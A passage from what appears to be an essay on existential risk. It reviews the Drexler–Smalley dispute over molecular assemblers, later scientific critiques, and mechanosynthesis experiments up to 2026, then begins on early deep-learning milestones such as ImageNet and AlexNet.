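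The Foresight Institute backed this up with a worked example in *Is the Revolution Real?*, its commentary on the dispute. In 1998 the chemist Stephen Walch and Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who worked on assembler designs, had calculated how a tool could add one carbon atom to a diamond surface. The tool holds the atom by a double bond, which consists of a strong sigma bond and a weaker pi bond that exists only while the two ends are lined up. The tool moves the carbon atom onto a pair of atoms in the surface, where it bonds with no energy barrier. The tool then turns 90 degrees, which breaks the pi bond, and pulls away, which breaks the sigma bond and leaves the carbon atom on the surface.

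The calculation answers the sticky fingers problem well because it shows how a tool can release an atom. A machine can break the bond between them in stages if the atom binds more strongly to the surface than to the tool. But the calculation covered only one reaction with one element, and nobody had carried out the reaction.

Freitas and Merkle answered the fat fingers problem by pointing out that many reactions involve only two partners, so one can sit on a surface while a single tip brings the other. Ho and Lee had already done this with a scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument whose fine metal tip can sense and move single atoms. If a tip turned out to be too crowded, ordinary chemistry could make parts of 10 to 100 atoms in bulk, and machines could then join these larger pieces. Ribosomes already work this way. They make proteins with every atom in its proper place without ever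 handling a loose atom, which would be impossible if the problem were truly fundamental.

They also noted that one workable design proves a technology possible, whereas a proof of impossibility must rule out every design, including those nobody has thought of. That is correct, but it doesn't show how likely a workable design is. Their estimate of timing was weak. The first hand-worked mechanical replicator dated from 1957 and the first automatic one from 2002, a gap of 45 years. They added 45 years to the 1970s, when biologists first assembled microscopic replicators by hand from pieces of amoebae, and suggested that an assembler or nanofactory might arrive between 2015 and 2019.

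### The letters of December 2003

On 1 December 2003 *Chemical and Engineering News* printed Drexler's open letter with three more letters in a cover feature headed *Nanotechnology*. Smalley apologised if he had misrepresented Drexler and took it as agreed that fingers would not work. He added that larger building blocks would need even more fingers, since each brings several atoms that might go astray. He then responded to Drexler's remark that assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes, do not need fingers. He accepted that a machine using something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry.

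Smalley used this concession to pose a dilemma. Enzymes, he wrote, work only in water, so a machine that depends on them cannot build anything that water would destroy. Biology has never made a crystal of silicon, or steel, copper, aluminium or titanium, and such a machine could not make a radio or a laser. If Drexler instead wanted enzyme-like tools that work without water, he was relying on a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries", and Smalley asked him to describe it.

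Drexler answered that a nanofactory has no enzymes or living cells and resembles an ordinary factory, with computers, conveyors and positioning devices of various sizes. A machine that holds both reacting molecules prevents most of the unwanted encounters that random motion in a liquid allows. It can also press them together in the best orientation while they vibrate against each other more than a trillion times a second, which gives them many chances to react. Groups of atoms fixed nearby can serve some of the functions of a solvent or catalyst. Drexler claimed that, for well-chosen reactants, such steps could run a million times a second as reliably as a computer switches.

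He treated Smalley's other questions, about damaged parts and error correction, as systems engineering problems. A factory could carry spare machines and keep running when some of them failed. If a particular reaction gave the wrong product, the designer would change the conditions or choose another target.

Smalley replied that Drexler had gone back to his "mechanical world". A robot arm that pushes two molecules together will cause a reaction, he wrote, but usually the wrong one. Drexler's advice to try other conditions or targets assumed that enough combinations would work, but Smalley had seen no convincing argument that the list of workable ones could be anything but "a very, very short list". He repeated that a tool precise enough to do the job would be much like an enzyme and would need a liquid.

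Smalley's last paragraphs were about children's fear of nanobots. Before he spoke to some 700 pupils near Houston, the organisers had asked them to write essays on why they were "nanogeeks", and he read the best thirty. Nearly half of the thirty writers assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most were deeply worried about them. Smalley accused Drexler and the people around him of having "scared our children", and promised that no such monster would exist.

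In 2004 *The New Atlantis*, an American journal about technology and society, wrote that the two men "seemed to be talking past each other". That describes the tone fairly, but some of the points they disputed can still be settled.

### Which objections survived

Smalley was wrong that enzymes work only in water. Foresight pointed out that Zaks and Klibanov had shown in *Science* in 1984 that many enzymes also work in organic solvents without water, and that a few can act on vapours without any liquid. This refutes one half of the dilemma as Smalley stated it. But it doesn't show that enzyme-like tools can build diamond or metal, because enzymes in dry solvents still make only the sorts of things that enzymes make.

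Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield and himself a sceptic, thought that Smalley's central argument proved far too much. *Did Smalley deliver a killer blow to Drexlerian MNT?* (2004), a post on his blog Soft Machines about molecular nanotechnology (MNT), describes a reaction as chemists do, as a journey through a landscape. Each point in the landscape is a possible arrangement of the atoms, and the height of the ground is its energy. With 20 atoms the landscape has 60 dimensions, and Smalley argued that a robot arm could never steer through so many.

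Jones pointed out that atoms in an ordinary flask react without any arms to steer them. The starting molecules and the products each lie in a deep energy valley, with a pass between them. Nearly all the other routes cross much higher energies, so the atoms almost always take the pass without guidance. If the number of dimensions made guiding a reaction hopeless, ordinary chemistry would be impossible too. Holding one molecule on a surface makes the task easier because it reduces the number of dimensions.

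He also cited an experiment in which Hla and colleagues used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to strip the iodine from two molecules of iodobenzene, push the remaining rings together and join them into a molecule of biphenyl. Jones suspected that Smalley's argument would have ruled this reaction out. But the researchers worked at 20 degrees above absolute zero, presumably to keep the molecules still, and the tip had to inject and withdraw electrons as well as push the rings together to make them react.

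Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who moves atoms with such microscopes, agreed about the chemistry. *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, an article in *IEEE Spectrum*, quotes him as saying that Smalley "misunderstood key aspects of mechanosynthesis", although he thought Smalley's other criticisms important. Moriarty himself objected that proponents extended schemes worked out for a few materials to practically every element.

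This complaint is close to Smalley's remark about the short list, which he made in the last of the four letters, so the exchange contains no reply to it. Drexler came closest to answering it in his previous letter, where he wrote that chemists already make an enormous variety of substances, including metals, semiconductors and diamond, and that control over position would extend the range. Chemists do get this variety, but by changing solvents, temperatures and catalysts from one step to the next. A nanofactory would need reactions that all work in the same sealed space with the same kinds of tool, and enough of them to build every part of the factory itself. In 2003 nobody could say whether there were enough.

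### Jones's physical criticisms

Jones accepted that single reactions might work but doubted the machine that would carry them out. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* (2004) he wrote that Drexler's technical book contained no obvious errors that would quickly invalidate it, and that its proposals did not obviously break physical laws. He objected that some of Drexler's estimates had become outdated as nanoscience advanced, and that many vital components were "black boxes" with no worked-out design.

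A year later, in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* (2005), he turned these doubts into research questions. The first was whether the parts would keep their shape. Designers draw tiny diamond gears as if each atom would stay where they put it, but surfaces often rearrange themselves into a more stable form, and experiments had found that some small diamond clusters end up with a coat of graphite-like carbon. A gear this small is nearly all surface, so its teeth might not stay as designed.

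Jones accepted Drexler's calculation of thermal motion at the tip of a stiff arm but doubted that an accurate tip was enough, since heat would also make the bearings and mountings of a real machine wobble. He wanted simulations of complete mechanisms in which heat moved every part, including the supports.

Jones found that the friction estimates in *Nanosystems* were much too low where he could compare them with detailed simulations by Harrison and colleagues from 1992. A nanofactory would have a huge internal area of sliding surfaces and would run at very high power, so even slight friction might heat it enough to make unstable parts rearrange.

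Drexler's electric motor combines these difficulties. It depends on electrons tunnelling, or jumping, across a small gap between parts that would stick if they touched. A tunnelling current falls roughly tenfold for each extra 0.1 nanometres of gap. A positional error of 0.02 nanometres, the figure given earlier for a stiff arm at room temperature, would change the current by about 60%, and an error of 0.2 nanometres would change it a hundredfold. The motor therefore needs a precision that Jones suspected heat would prevent, and nobody had specified its materials.

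His fifth challenge concerned the factory wall. Stray water or oxygen would react with the exposed machinery and ruin it, so the interior must stay an almost perfect vacuum while raw materials come in and products go out. Drexler pointed to the pumps in cell membranes as evidence that machines can sort molecules. Jones answered that those pumps work because they are flexible, and that a cell does not need them to be perfectly selective, whereas the factory would have to keep out nearly all water and oxygen.

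The last challenge was how to develop assemblers from existing technology, and proponents disagreed about this. Drexler wanted to begin with soft, wet machines like those in cells and later move to dry diamond ones. Jones could not see how anyone would move between two such incompatible environments. Freitas and Merkle wanted to build diamond directly with microscope tips, and Moriarty examined Freitas's plan in an eight-page letter to Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. The plan required a cluster of diamond to grow into a pyramid, and according to Jones, Moriarty concluded that it very probably would not. Jones noted that proponents tended to answer such criticism by proposing a different scheme, and that each scheme they discarded took them further from a machine that could build nearly anything.

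These criticisms bear on when the technology might arrive. Phoenix's centre thought a working fabricator plausible within a decade. Jones found this highly implausible even if all the science had been ready, which it was not. When a reader brought up prize money, Jones compared his list to a referee's report on a $50 million proposal for molecular nanotechnology. He would reject the proposal but award $2 million for preliminary studies and ask the applicants to come back in two years.

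Proponents took the critiques by Jones and Moriarty much better than they had taken Smalley's. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group working on diamond mechanosynthesis, welcomed the two men's critiques and added their points to its own list of unsolved problems. In a later interview, which Foresight excerpted in *what kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use*, Jones said he knew of little progress on his six questions.

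Jones did expect some powerful form of nanotechnology. In *The future of nanotechnology*, an article for *Physics World*, Jones (2004) wrote that the idea of grey goo was probably mistaken, but that radical nanotechnology could still bring great benefits. He favoured machines that work on the same principles as living cells. A catastrophe caused by such machines would look rather like one caused by engineered germs, which Bostrom had listed as a separate risk.

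### The official reviews

In 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, Britain's national academies of science and engineering, reviewed all of nanotechnology. They reported that they knew of no evidence in refereed journals that the tiny machines proposed for molecular manufacturing could exist, and of no interest in building them among mainstream scientists or in industry.

The academies gave little support for this statement. According to Open Philanthropy, they discussed the subject on only two pages, and cited the Drexler–Smalley letters, one paper co-authored by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of the Harvard chemist George Whitesides. They also seem to have been thinking of the roaming, atom-by-atom assemblers of 1986 rather than the nanofactory. Drexler had published calculations in refereed journals since 1981, so the academies can only have meant that nobody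 had demonstrated such a machine. Their statement is poor evidence about the physics, though it is good evidence of what British scientists thought in 2004.

The American review began with a dispute over what it would study. An earlier version of the Nanotechnology Research and Development Act called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was technically sound. The final version, which became law two days after *Chemical and Engineering News* printed the letters, called only for a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules in a liquid arrange themselves into an ordered structure. Self-assembly already existed, so the new study was hardly worth doing. *The New Atlantis* reported that an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, had admitted approaching Senator John McCain's staff to have the original study removed.

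This question went to a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. The committee chose to answer a broader question as well and published its findings in *A Matter of Size* (2006). It explained that self-assembly alone cannot make very complicated things, because errors add up. At a hypothetical error rate of one in a million per step, a part that takes a million steps comes out perfect about 37% of the time, and a part that takes ten million steps about once in 22,000 tries. Practical manufacturing has to prevent or correct errors along the way, as Drexler intended his factories to do.

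The committee identified no specific mistake in Drexler's proposal. It said that his arguments used accepted scientific knowledge but were hard to evaluate because nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas in a laboratory. Calculations can show that a structure would be stable once it exists, but not how to build it. The range of reactions, error rates, speed and energy efficiency that such factories might eventually achieve "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". The committee recommended funding experiments that would connect the theory to things people could make.

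It compared Drexler's work with two other pieces of visionary engineering, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on exploring space with rockets and studies of space elevators that would climb carbon cables. The first satellite went up 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, and nobody has yet built a space elevator. One reasonable reading is that assemblers might take half a century or never arrive. That reading makes an assembler by 2020 much less likely but leaves a substantial chance over the long run, whereas Smalley's conclusion would rule assemblers out entirely.

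### Scientific standing and the lists of risks

In 1997 Smalley said that chemists had first regarded this field as a "lunatic fringe", but that younger ones were starting to ask whether they could build the things its members described. By 2006 the National Research Council placed Drexler's work outside the mainstream of both science and engineering. Neither Smalley nor the official reviewers had refuted it, and Smalley's two best-known arguments, about fingers and water, had failed. But a Nobel laureate had dismissed the assembler as a "futurist's daydream", and industry lobbyists wanted nothing to do with it. It is hard to say how much the dispute itself contributed to this loss of standing, because many scientists had never taken the proposal seriously. Jones observed that they found it too futuristic, and too thin on practical detail, to be worth criticising.

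Smalley's arguments did not lead the writers who put AI at the top of their lists to do so. Yudkowsky dated his change of mind about AI to late 2002, before Drexler and Smalley's letters, and attributed it to his own designs. In 2008 he still described a hostile AI building molecular machines from mail-order DNA, and in 2014 Bostrom still described a superintelligence using nanofactories. Anyone who accepted Smalley's conclusion would have had to drop those scenarios. Phoenix was one of eight people whose letters about the dispute *Chemical and Engineering News* published in January 2004 as *Drexler and Smalley: Views from the gallery*, and four years later he co-wrote the chapter on nanotechnology in Bostrom's collection. Open Philanthropy did weigh the dispute when setting its priorities in 2015, and found no conclusive refutation of assemblers in it.

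Shalizi is a partial exception outside that circle. He gave no reason when he recorded his loss of belief in March 2004, a little over three months after the letters appeared. In July 2026 he added a recommendation to his page *Nanotechnology* to read the exchange, along with Jones, for "part of the anti-Drexler case". But he gave more weight to what happened afterwards, when molecular technology kept improving and even people Drexler had inspired ended up doing work that was wetter and more chemical than rigid machines.

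The dispute probably affected the ranking of existential risks mostly by influencing what scientists chose to work on. In 2005 Jones, who sat on panels that award research money, denied that a political conspiracy was keeping funds from molecular manufacturing. He said very few scientists applied because very few thought it had "the remotest chance of working". The absence of assemblers in 2016 is therefore weaker evidence that they are impossible than it would be if large teams had spent the decade trying to build one.

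## What laboratories achieved toward molecular manufacturing after 2003

Laboratory work can be measured against Drexler's targets in *Nanosystems*: placement accurate to about 0.1 nanometres, more than a million operations a second from each device, and production of a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If each device placed one atom per operation and performed a million operations a second, a factory would need about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices working at once to place them all in 10,000 seconds.

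Open Philanthropy described two routes towards such a factory. Researchers on the hard route use microscopes to place atoms one by one. Those on the soft route design DNA, proteins and similar molecules that assemble themselves in water, and hope to use them later to build stiffer machines. Drexler and Jones preferred the soft route, while Moriarty had more hope for the hard one.

### Placing atoms with microscopes

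IBM's researchers spelled out their company's name with xenon atoms that lay loosely on a nickel surface. Manufacturing requires strong chemical bonds, and progress with those was slower. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers learned to knock single hydrogen atoms off a silicon surface with electrons from the microscope's tip. A gas then reacts only with the bare spots. Researchers have used this method to build transistors around a single atom, but the gas molecules arrive in random orientations, so exact placement works for only a few elements, such as phosphorus and arsenic.

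In 2008 a group at Osaka University wrote the letters "Si" in a layer of tin by pressing a microscope's tip against the surface until atoms of silicon and tin swapped places. The group worked at room temperature and placed 12 atoms in about an hour and a half, a rate about 450 million times slower than Drexler's target for a single device.

None of this was mechanosynthesis of the kind Drexler proposed for diamond. At a debate in Nottingham in 2005, Moriarty pointed out that nobody had done even the most basic step, pulling one hydrogen atom off a diamond surface with a tool. According to IEEE Spectrum, he then won funding for a proposal to do such experiments and began the work. In an interview some years later, he reported that the work was going badly on diamond and somewhat better on silicon.

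One difficulty was the tip itself. A metal tip ends in an arrangement of atoms that the operator usually doesn't know, and touching the surface can change it. Without knowing that arrangement, a chemist cannot plan a reaction that involves the tip. In 2012, Moriarty's group published a study of how the state of the tip affects what a microscope records on silicon at 5 degrees above absolute zero.

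Barrera and colleagues work at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, and Freitas and Merkle are among their co-authors. They got around the problem by swapping the roles of tip and surface. Their moving probe ends in a flat silicon crystal tens of nanometres across, and tall molecules standing on the opposite surface serve as the tips. Each molecule has three legs, a rigid cage and a head of two carbon atoms capped with iodine. Chemists made the molecules in bulk, so they all have the same known structure. The operator can inspect one spot on the probe with several molecules in turn.

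To remove a hydrogen atom, the operator knocks off the iodine with a voltage, exposing a highly reactive carbon atom. The operator then lines this carbon up with the chosen hydrogen, sets the voltage to zero and moves the two surfaces together. At a distance, an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts (the usual unit for the energy of single bonds) keeps the hydrogen in place, and heat in a very cold microscope supplies far too little energy to overcome it. The barrier shrinks to nothing as the surfaces approach, and the hydrogen moves to the carbon. In the case the team describes, the operator advanced by 0.2 nanometres, took an image, and repeated this 0.05 nanometres deeper each time until the hydrogen came off at 0.35 nanometres. The method worked in 27 of 28 trials.

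Five months later the company reported adding atoms. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) removed two neighbouring hydrogen atoms from a hydrogen-coated silicon surface, cooled to 4 degrees above absolute zero, to make a reactive site. They pressed a molecule's two-carbon head against the site and pulled back. The bond between the head and the molecule's cage broke, leaving the two carbon atoms on the silicon.

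The team placed a carbon pair successfully in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. It drew an X from nine pairs, or 18 atoms, and the pattern remained unchanged over days to weeks of observation. At that success rate, nine placements in a row would succeed a little more than half the time.

The team also stacked one carbon pair on another to make a chain of four carbon atoms. Building two such chains side by side takes four steps, with success rates of 93%, 97%, 92% and 84%, so all four would succeed on the first attempt about 70% of the time. A sequence of a hundred steps, each with a 93% success rate, would finish without an error about once in a thousand tries. The National Research Council assumed one error in a million steps in its example.

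The choice of tool and surface greatly affects the result. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same molecule on bare silicon, where it left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. The outcome depends largely on which bond breaks first when the operator withdraws the tool. The calculated bond strengths were 5.21 electronvolts between the carbon and the tool and 5.18 between the carbon and the silicon, too close to predict which would break first.

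Blue and colleagues then shortened the tool's legs and replaced the germanium atom in its cage with carbon, which raised the strength of the tool's own bond to 5.49 electronvolts. The new tool removed a silicon atom in 63 of 63 attempts at 4 degrees above absolute zero and in 100 of 100 at 77 degrees, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Even 100 successes in 100 attempts are consistent with a failure rate of nearly 4%. The team used the tool to cut an L-shaped pattern about ten atoms in size. When one operation left a stray silicon atom on the surface, they removed it with another operation, a simple form of error correction.

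These results largely answer Smalley's point about sticky fingers, at least for these reactions, because chemists controlled what the tool held and released by changing its structure. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article in a newsletter for people interested in cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), reaches much the same conclusion. Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, an announcement about the work of the co-author Damian Allis, claims too much when it credits the company with settling a thirty-year debate over feasibility. Smalley also doubted that enough reactions would work, and the company has so far reported only a few of the many a factory would need: removing hydrogen, removing silicon, and adding carbon pairs to silicon or to other carbon.

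### How close the microscopes come to the targets

The experiments meet Drexler's target for precision, since the operators position the tools to better than 0.1 nanometres. But the experiments run in extreme cold, which reduces the error from heat to about half its room-temperature size at 77 degrees above absolute zero and about a ninth at 4 degrees. The cold therefore removes much of the problem that Drexler meant to solve with stiff machinery, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether stiff machinery would solve it in a warm factory.

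The targets for speed and scale are as remote as ever. Cowie and colleagues give no operating speed, but each placement takes several approaches, with an image after each one. Each tool molecule delivers only one load, so the operator then has to find a fresh one. At the company's present stage, a structure of 18 carbon atoms counts as large.

Blue and colleagues also encountered the first of Jones's six challenges, that surfaces tend to rearrange themselves. When they removed silicon atoms from neighbouring rows of the bare crystal, the remaining atoms spontaneously formed new pairs in a different position, even at 4 degrees above absolute zero. Some shifted while the microscope was scanning them. The carbon pairs on Cowie's hydrogen-coated surface did not move, which suggests that a hydrogen coating can hold a structure in shape. But a gear or tool needs some exposed, reactive surface to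 work.

### DNA, molecular machines and designed proteins

In 2007 the Foresight Institute and Battelle, an American research organisation that manages national laboratories, published a technology roadmap for "productive nanosystems", systems of molecular machines that make other atomically precise things. Drexler helped lead the work. The roadmap gave considerable attention to the soft route, especially to designs in which proteins and other small components would attach at chosen points to a large DNA framework and do the chemistry.

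The DNA part of this plan has gone well. In DNA origami, short strands bind to particular places on a single strand about 7,000 nucleotides long and fold it into the designer's chosen shape. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) describes boxes, gears and rotors made this way, and structures that change shape in response to acidity, light or another strand of DNA. All the copies in a batch fold at the same time, so a small batch contains about 10¹² of them.

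A flat piece of DNA origami has around 200 separately addressable points in an area of 8,000 to 10,000 square nanometres, so the points are six or seven nanometres apart, more than sixty times Drexler's 0.1 nanometres. Designers can fix a dye, a metal particle or an enzyme at a chosen point, but they cannot place individual atoms at will. A batch of a trillion copies weighs about eight millionths of a gram, so a kilogram would take more than a hundred million batches. Shvydun and colleagues consider scaling up a huge barrier, because every step from small parts to large objects adds ways to fail.

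In 2010 Ned Seeman, who founded DNA nanotechnology, and his colleagues built an assembly line out of DNA. A DNA "walker" moved along an origami track past three stations, each holding a gold particle. The researchers could set each station to transfer its particle to the walker or keep it, so the line could make eight different products. This showed that a molecular system can follow a program. But the line joined ready-made particles of thousands of atoms each, and the researchers had to add new strands of DNA to drive each step.

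Drexler has described a more ambitious device, a kind of 3D printer that would work in water. Light-controlled molecular motors would move its head in steps of about a nanometre. The head would uncover reactive spots on a surface, where building blocks from the water would attach. He accepted that heat would make such a printer too unsteady to position small molecules, but he intended it as an early machine for building stiffer ones. Jones could not see how anyone would make that transition.

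Chemists have also built machines from single small molecules, and the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to Ben Feringa and two others for this work. The machine closest to an assembler is perhaps one that David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester reported in 2013. A ring slides along a molecular thread, picks up amino acids in the order they are attached, and joins them into a short chain, much as a ribosome does. It takes about 12 hours to add each amino acid, while a ribosome adds around 20 a second. The thread determines the product, so making a different chain requires synthesising a different machine.

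Progress in proteins matters most for the soft route. In 1981 Drexler named protein design as the first step on his path to molecular machinery, but for decades nobody could reliably predict how a new protein would fold. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold largely solved this problem for single proteins, and generative models can now propose proteins for a chosen shape. *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnologies*, a post that quotes Drexler's 1981 forecast, presents these tools as the end of "40 years of disappointing progress".

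The claim is plausible for the first step, since designers can now get components much faster than the roadmap could have anticipated. They would still have to assemble those components into a machine that holds a reactive molecule, moves it to a programmed place and releases it, and proteins remain soft and mostly work in water. In Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario, an AI got from protein folding to a crude molecular machine within about a week. Years after AlphaFold, human designers have not built one, though this is weak evidence of what a superintelligence could do with the same knowledge.

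### Forecasts that have come due

Advocates of molecular manufacturing often predicted when it would arrive. According to *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, a blog post on why such predictions slipped, Drexler expected in 1986 that assemblers would take thirty years. In *The slow road to digital matter*, a recent post on his blog Soft Machines, Jones recalls that Ray Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that "full molecular nanotechnology" would arrive around 2025 and superhuman AI in 2029.

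| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1986 | Assemblers | 2016 | None exists |
| Freitas and Merkle, 2004 | An assembler or nanofactory | 2015 to 2019 | None exists |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Full molecular nanotechnology | About 2025 | None exists |
| Phoenix, 2014 | A cubic micrometre of atomically precise material, if a well-designed starter project begins | Five years from the start | Condition apparently unmet |
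| Moriarty, about 2011 | A hope that computers will build nanostructures without an operator | 2040 | Pending |

Phoenix's forecast is hard to score because it was conditional. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), notes from an interview for Open Philanthropy's review, he imagined a loose community of hobbyists and academics who would use DNA to build molecular tools that could make more such tools. He did not expect them to produce a nanofactory soon, but he thought a secret government programme might need as few as ten years to develop the technology. Even his modest target would require placing far more atoms than the Ottawa laboratory has, since a cubic micrometre of plastic contains tens of billions.

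The unconditional forecasts failed. Kurzweil also seems to have been wrong to expect nanotechnology to arrive a few years before superhuman AI. His AI forecast looks much better than his nanotechnology forecast.

### Too little effort or too hard a problem

Drexler told Open Philanthropy that misconceptions about the technology, and disagreement over whether and how to build it, were holding up progress. Research groups pursued short-term goals, and hardly anyone coordinated work towards complete systems. Spending figures support his account. The United States budget for 2015 included more than $1.5 billion for the National Nanotechnology Initiative, but Open Philanthropy found no focused effort on atomically precise manufacturing anywhere. In 2014 Phoenix put worldwide spending on it at about $1 million a year, assuming there were no secret projects. The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing,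 a non-profit devoted to the subject, had revenue of $2,194 in 2013.

Phoenix said that scientists in the field began to face limits on their careers in the mid-1990s. He blamed both doubts about feasibility and leaders of the wider nanotechnology industry who feared that talk of danger would cost them funding. *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* adds an economic explanation. Private investors avoid projects that take 10 to 20 years, and whoever builds the first assembler may earn little from it, because others will soon use assemblers to make better ones. Computer vision and speech recognition, by contrast, had paying customers long before anyone built a general AI.

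Jones accepts that some ambitious research struggles to get funding, but he thinks progress has been slow mainly because the science is hard. In *The slow road to digital matter* he doubts that a hostile establishment blocked the field, because a young scientist can make a career by proving a Nobel laureate wrong and because the American dispute did not constrain researchers in other countries. He asks why China has not achieved molecular manufacturing if it is easy.

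Jones also suspects that Drexler drew the wrong lesson from biology. The molecular machines in cells work in warm water, where random motion is constant, surfaces stick and momentum hardly matters. Cells exploit these conditions through self-assembly and flexible parts that change shape, while Drexler's factory would copy the rigid machinery of the everyday world at a scale where different forces dominate. He points to the particles that carry messenger RNA in covid vaccines as a success for the cell-like approach.

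In the comments on *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, a physicist who wrote a doctoral thesis on scanning tunnelling microscopy reported that, in the best vacuum the physicist could prepare, a gas molecule struck any given point less than once a week. At about that rate, nearly 2% of the exposed sites on a highly reactive surface would pick up a stray molecule in the 10,000 seconds that Drexler allowed for making a kilogram. The physicist granted that a better vacuum is possible, though slow and expensive, and doubted that anyone would print structures of more than about 200 atoms by placing single atoms. No work from Ottawa has yet tested that limit.

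The physicist also warned that heat sometimes makes molecular ratchets, devices meant to move only forwards, slip backwards. Another commenter answered that an engineer can use more energy. Using 20 times the typical thermal energy on each step cuts the chance of a slip to about one in 500 million. At a million steps a second, a device would still slip about every eight minutes, but with twice that energy it would slip about once in 7,500 years. Slips caused by heat therefore look manageable, but contamination looks harder to deal with.

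CBN Nano Technologies received C$40 million of public money towards a C$220 million project in atomically precise manufacturing, according to the Government of Canada's press release *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader* (2019). Its sister company, which prints banknotes and passports, wanted new security features against forgery. Henderson (2019), in *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification*, reported that the project would last five years and aimed to commercialise the technology.

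The budget was worth roughly US$165 million. In 2014 Jones had estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field. Drexler's supporters had previously lacked funding on this scale. Freitas and Merkle were involved, and the 2025 paper had about sixty authors.

Money clearly helped. For twenty years after Moriarty complained that nobody had done the experiment, small academic efforts produced little mechanosynthesis. Then one well-funded company reported removing hydrogen, removing silicon and placing carbon within about six months. That counts against Smalley's view and supports Drexler's complaint about neglect. But the company, founded in 2017, took eight years to publish its first mechanical removal of a hydrogen atom from silicon. The five years planned in 2019 ended before any of these results appeared, and the results are far from a commercial factory.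 Phoenix and Drexler had suggested to Open Philanthropy that, with enough investment and agreement on the path, the technology might reach a dangerous level within a decade. The Ottawa company's pace makes that schedule look much too short.

Drexler could fairly object that the company chose the hard route, which he thought less promising. The soft route is a less direct test, because thousands of biologists and chemists worked on DNA and proteins for their own purposes. They had funding, won prizes and made steady progress, but their work did not lead to programmable positional assembly. A project aimed at that goal might have got there sooner. Lack of effort probably explains much of why the first reactions came so late, but the difficulty of the science better explains why a factory is still distant now that those reactions have been achieved.

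### What the missing assemblers show

The absence of assemblers is strong evidence against forecasts that they would arrive early, even for someone certain that they are possible. Suppose, with invented figures, that such a person thinks it equally likely that assemblers have a 50% chance or a 5% chance of arriving in any given decade. That person would put the chance of arrival in the next decade at 27.5%. After two decades without an assembler, the probability that the 50% figure is right would fall to about 22%, and the chance of arrival in the following decade would fall to about 15%.

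Missing assemblers are much weaker evidence about whether anyone could ever build one, and how weak depends on how hard people have tried. Suppose that someone starts by giving assemblers a 50% chance of being possible in principle:

| Invented case | Chance that an assembler would exist by now, if possible | Chance that assemblers are possible, given that none exists |
|---|---|---|
| Large, well-funded effort | 60% | 29% |
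| Very small effort | 5% | 49% |

This person should lose confidence if a large programme failed, but hardly any if only a few small projects did, since those would almost certainly not have produced assemblers whether or not assemblers are possible. Spending on molecular manufacturing was about $1 million a year, against $1.5 billion for nanotechnology in general, so the years before 2016 are close to the second row. The Foresight Institute also noted that little effort had gone since 2008 into settling the dispute between Drexler's approach and Jones's.

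A technology that nobody funds is also unlikely to arrive soon, however feasible it is. Someone ranking existential risks in 2016 could therefore sharply lower their estimate of the near-term risk from nanotechnology without deciding whether Drexler or Smalley was right. The Ottawa experiments came about a decade too late to influence that judgement. They make mechanosynthesis more credible as chemistry, but placing 18 atoms gives little reason to expect a nanofactory soon.

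## What deep learning achieved from 2012 to 2016

While molecular manufacturing had almost no money or researchers, neural networks went from an unfashionable branch of AI to its main method. Three results made people outside the field notice. In 2012 a network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, in 2013 another learned to play Atari games from the screen image, and in 2016 a program beat one of the world's best Go players. None of these systems could hurt anyone, so they matter to existential risk because of what they implied about later systems.

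### ImageNet and the 2012 network

ImageNet is a collection of some 14 million labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly contest that ImageNet's makers ran from 2010. They gave each team about 1.2 million photographs to learn from, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories. Many of the categories were hard to tell apart, including more than 120 breeds of dog. The teams then ran their programs on 100,000 new photographs whose labels the organisers kept secret.

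Each photograph had only one official label but might contain several objects, so a program could make five guesses about it. The top-5 error is the share of photographs for which all five guesses were wrong. Random guessing would give an error of 99.5%.

The best early entries worked in two stages. Engineers wrote procedures that picked out features such as edges and patches of colour, and a learning program then worked out which combinations of features matched each category. In 2012 a University of Toronto team entered a network, now known as AlexNet, that learned both stages from raw pixels.

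*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the network, which had 60 million weights and eight layers, five of them convolutional. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so once the network learns to detect a pattern in one place, it can detect it anywhere. The final layer gives a probability for each of the 1,000 categories.

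The team trained the network on the 1.2 million photographs about 90 times over, which took five to six days on two gaming graphics chips. With 60 million weights, the network could have memorised the photographs without learning anything general. To prevent this, the team trained it on randomly cropped and mirrored versions of each picture. They also switched off a random half of the units in some layers at each step, so that no unit could depend on particular others.

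| Year | Winning team | Top-5 error | Fall since the previous year (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and the University of Illinois | 28.2% | |
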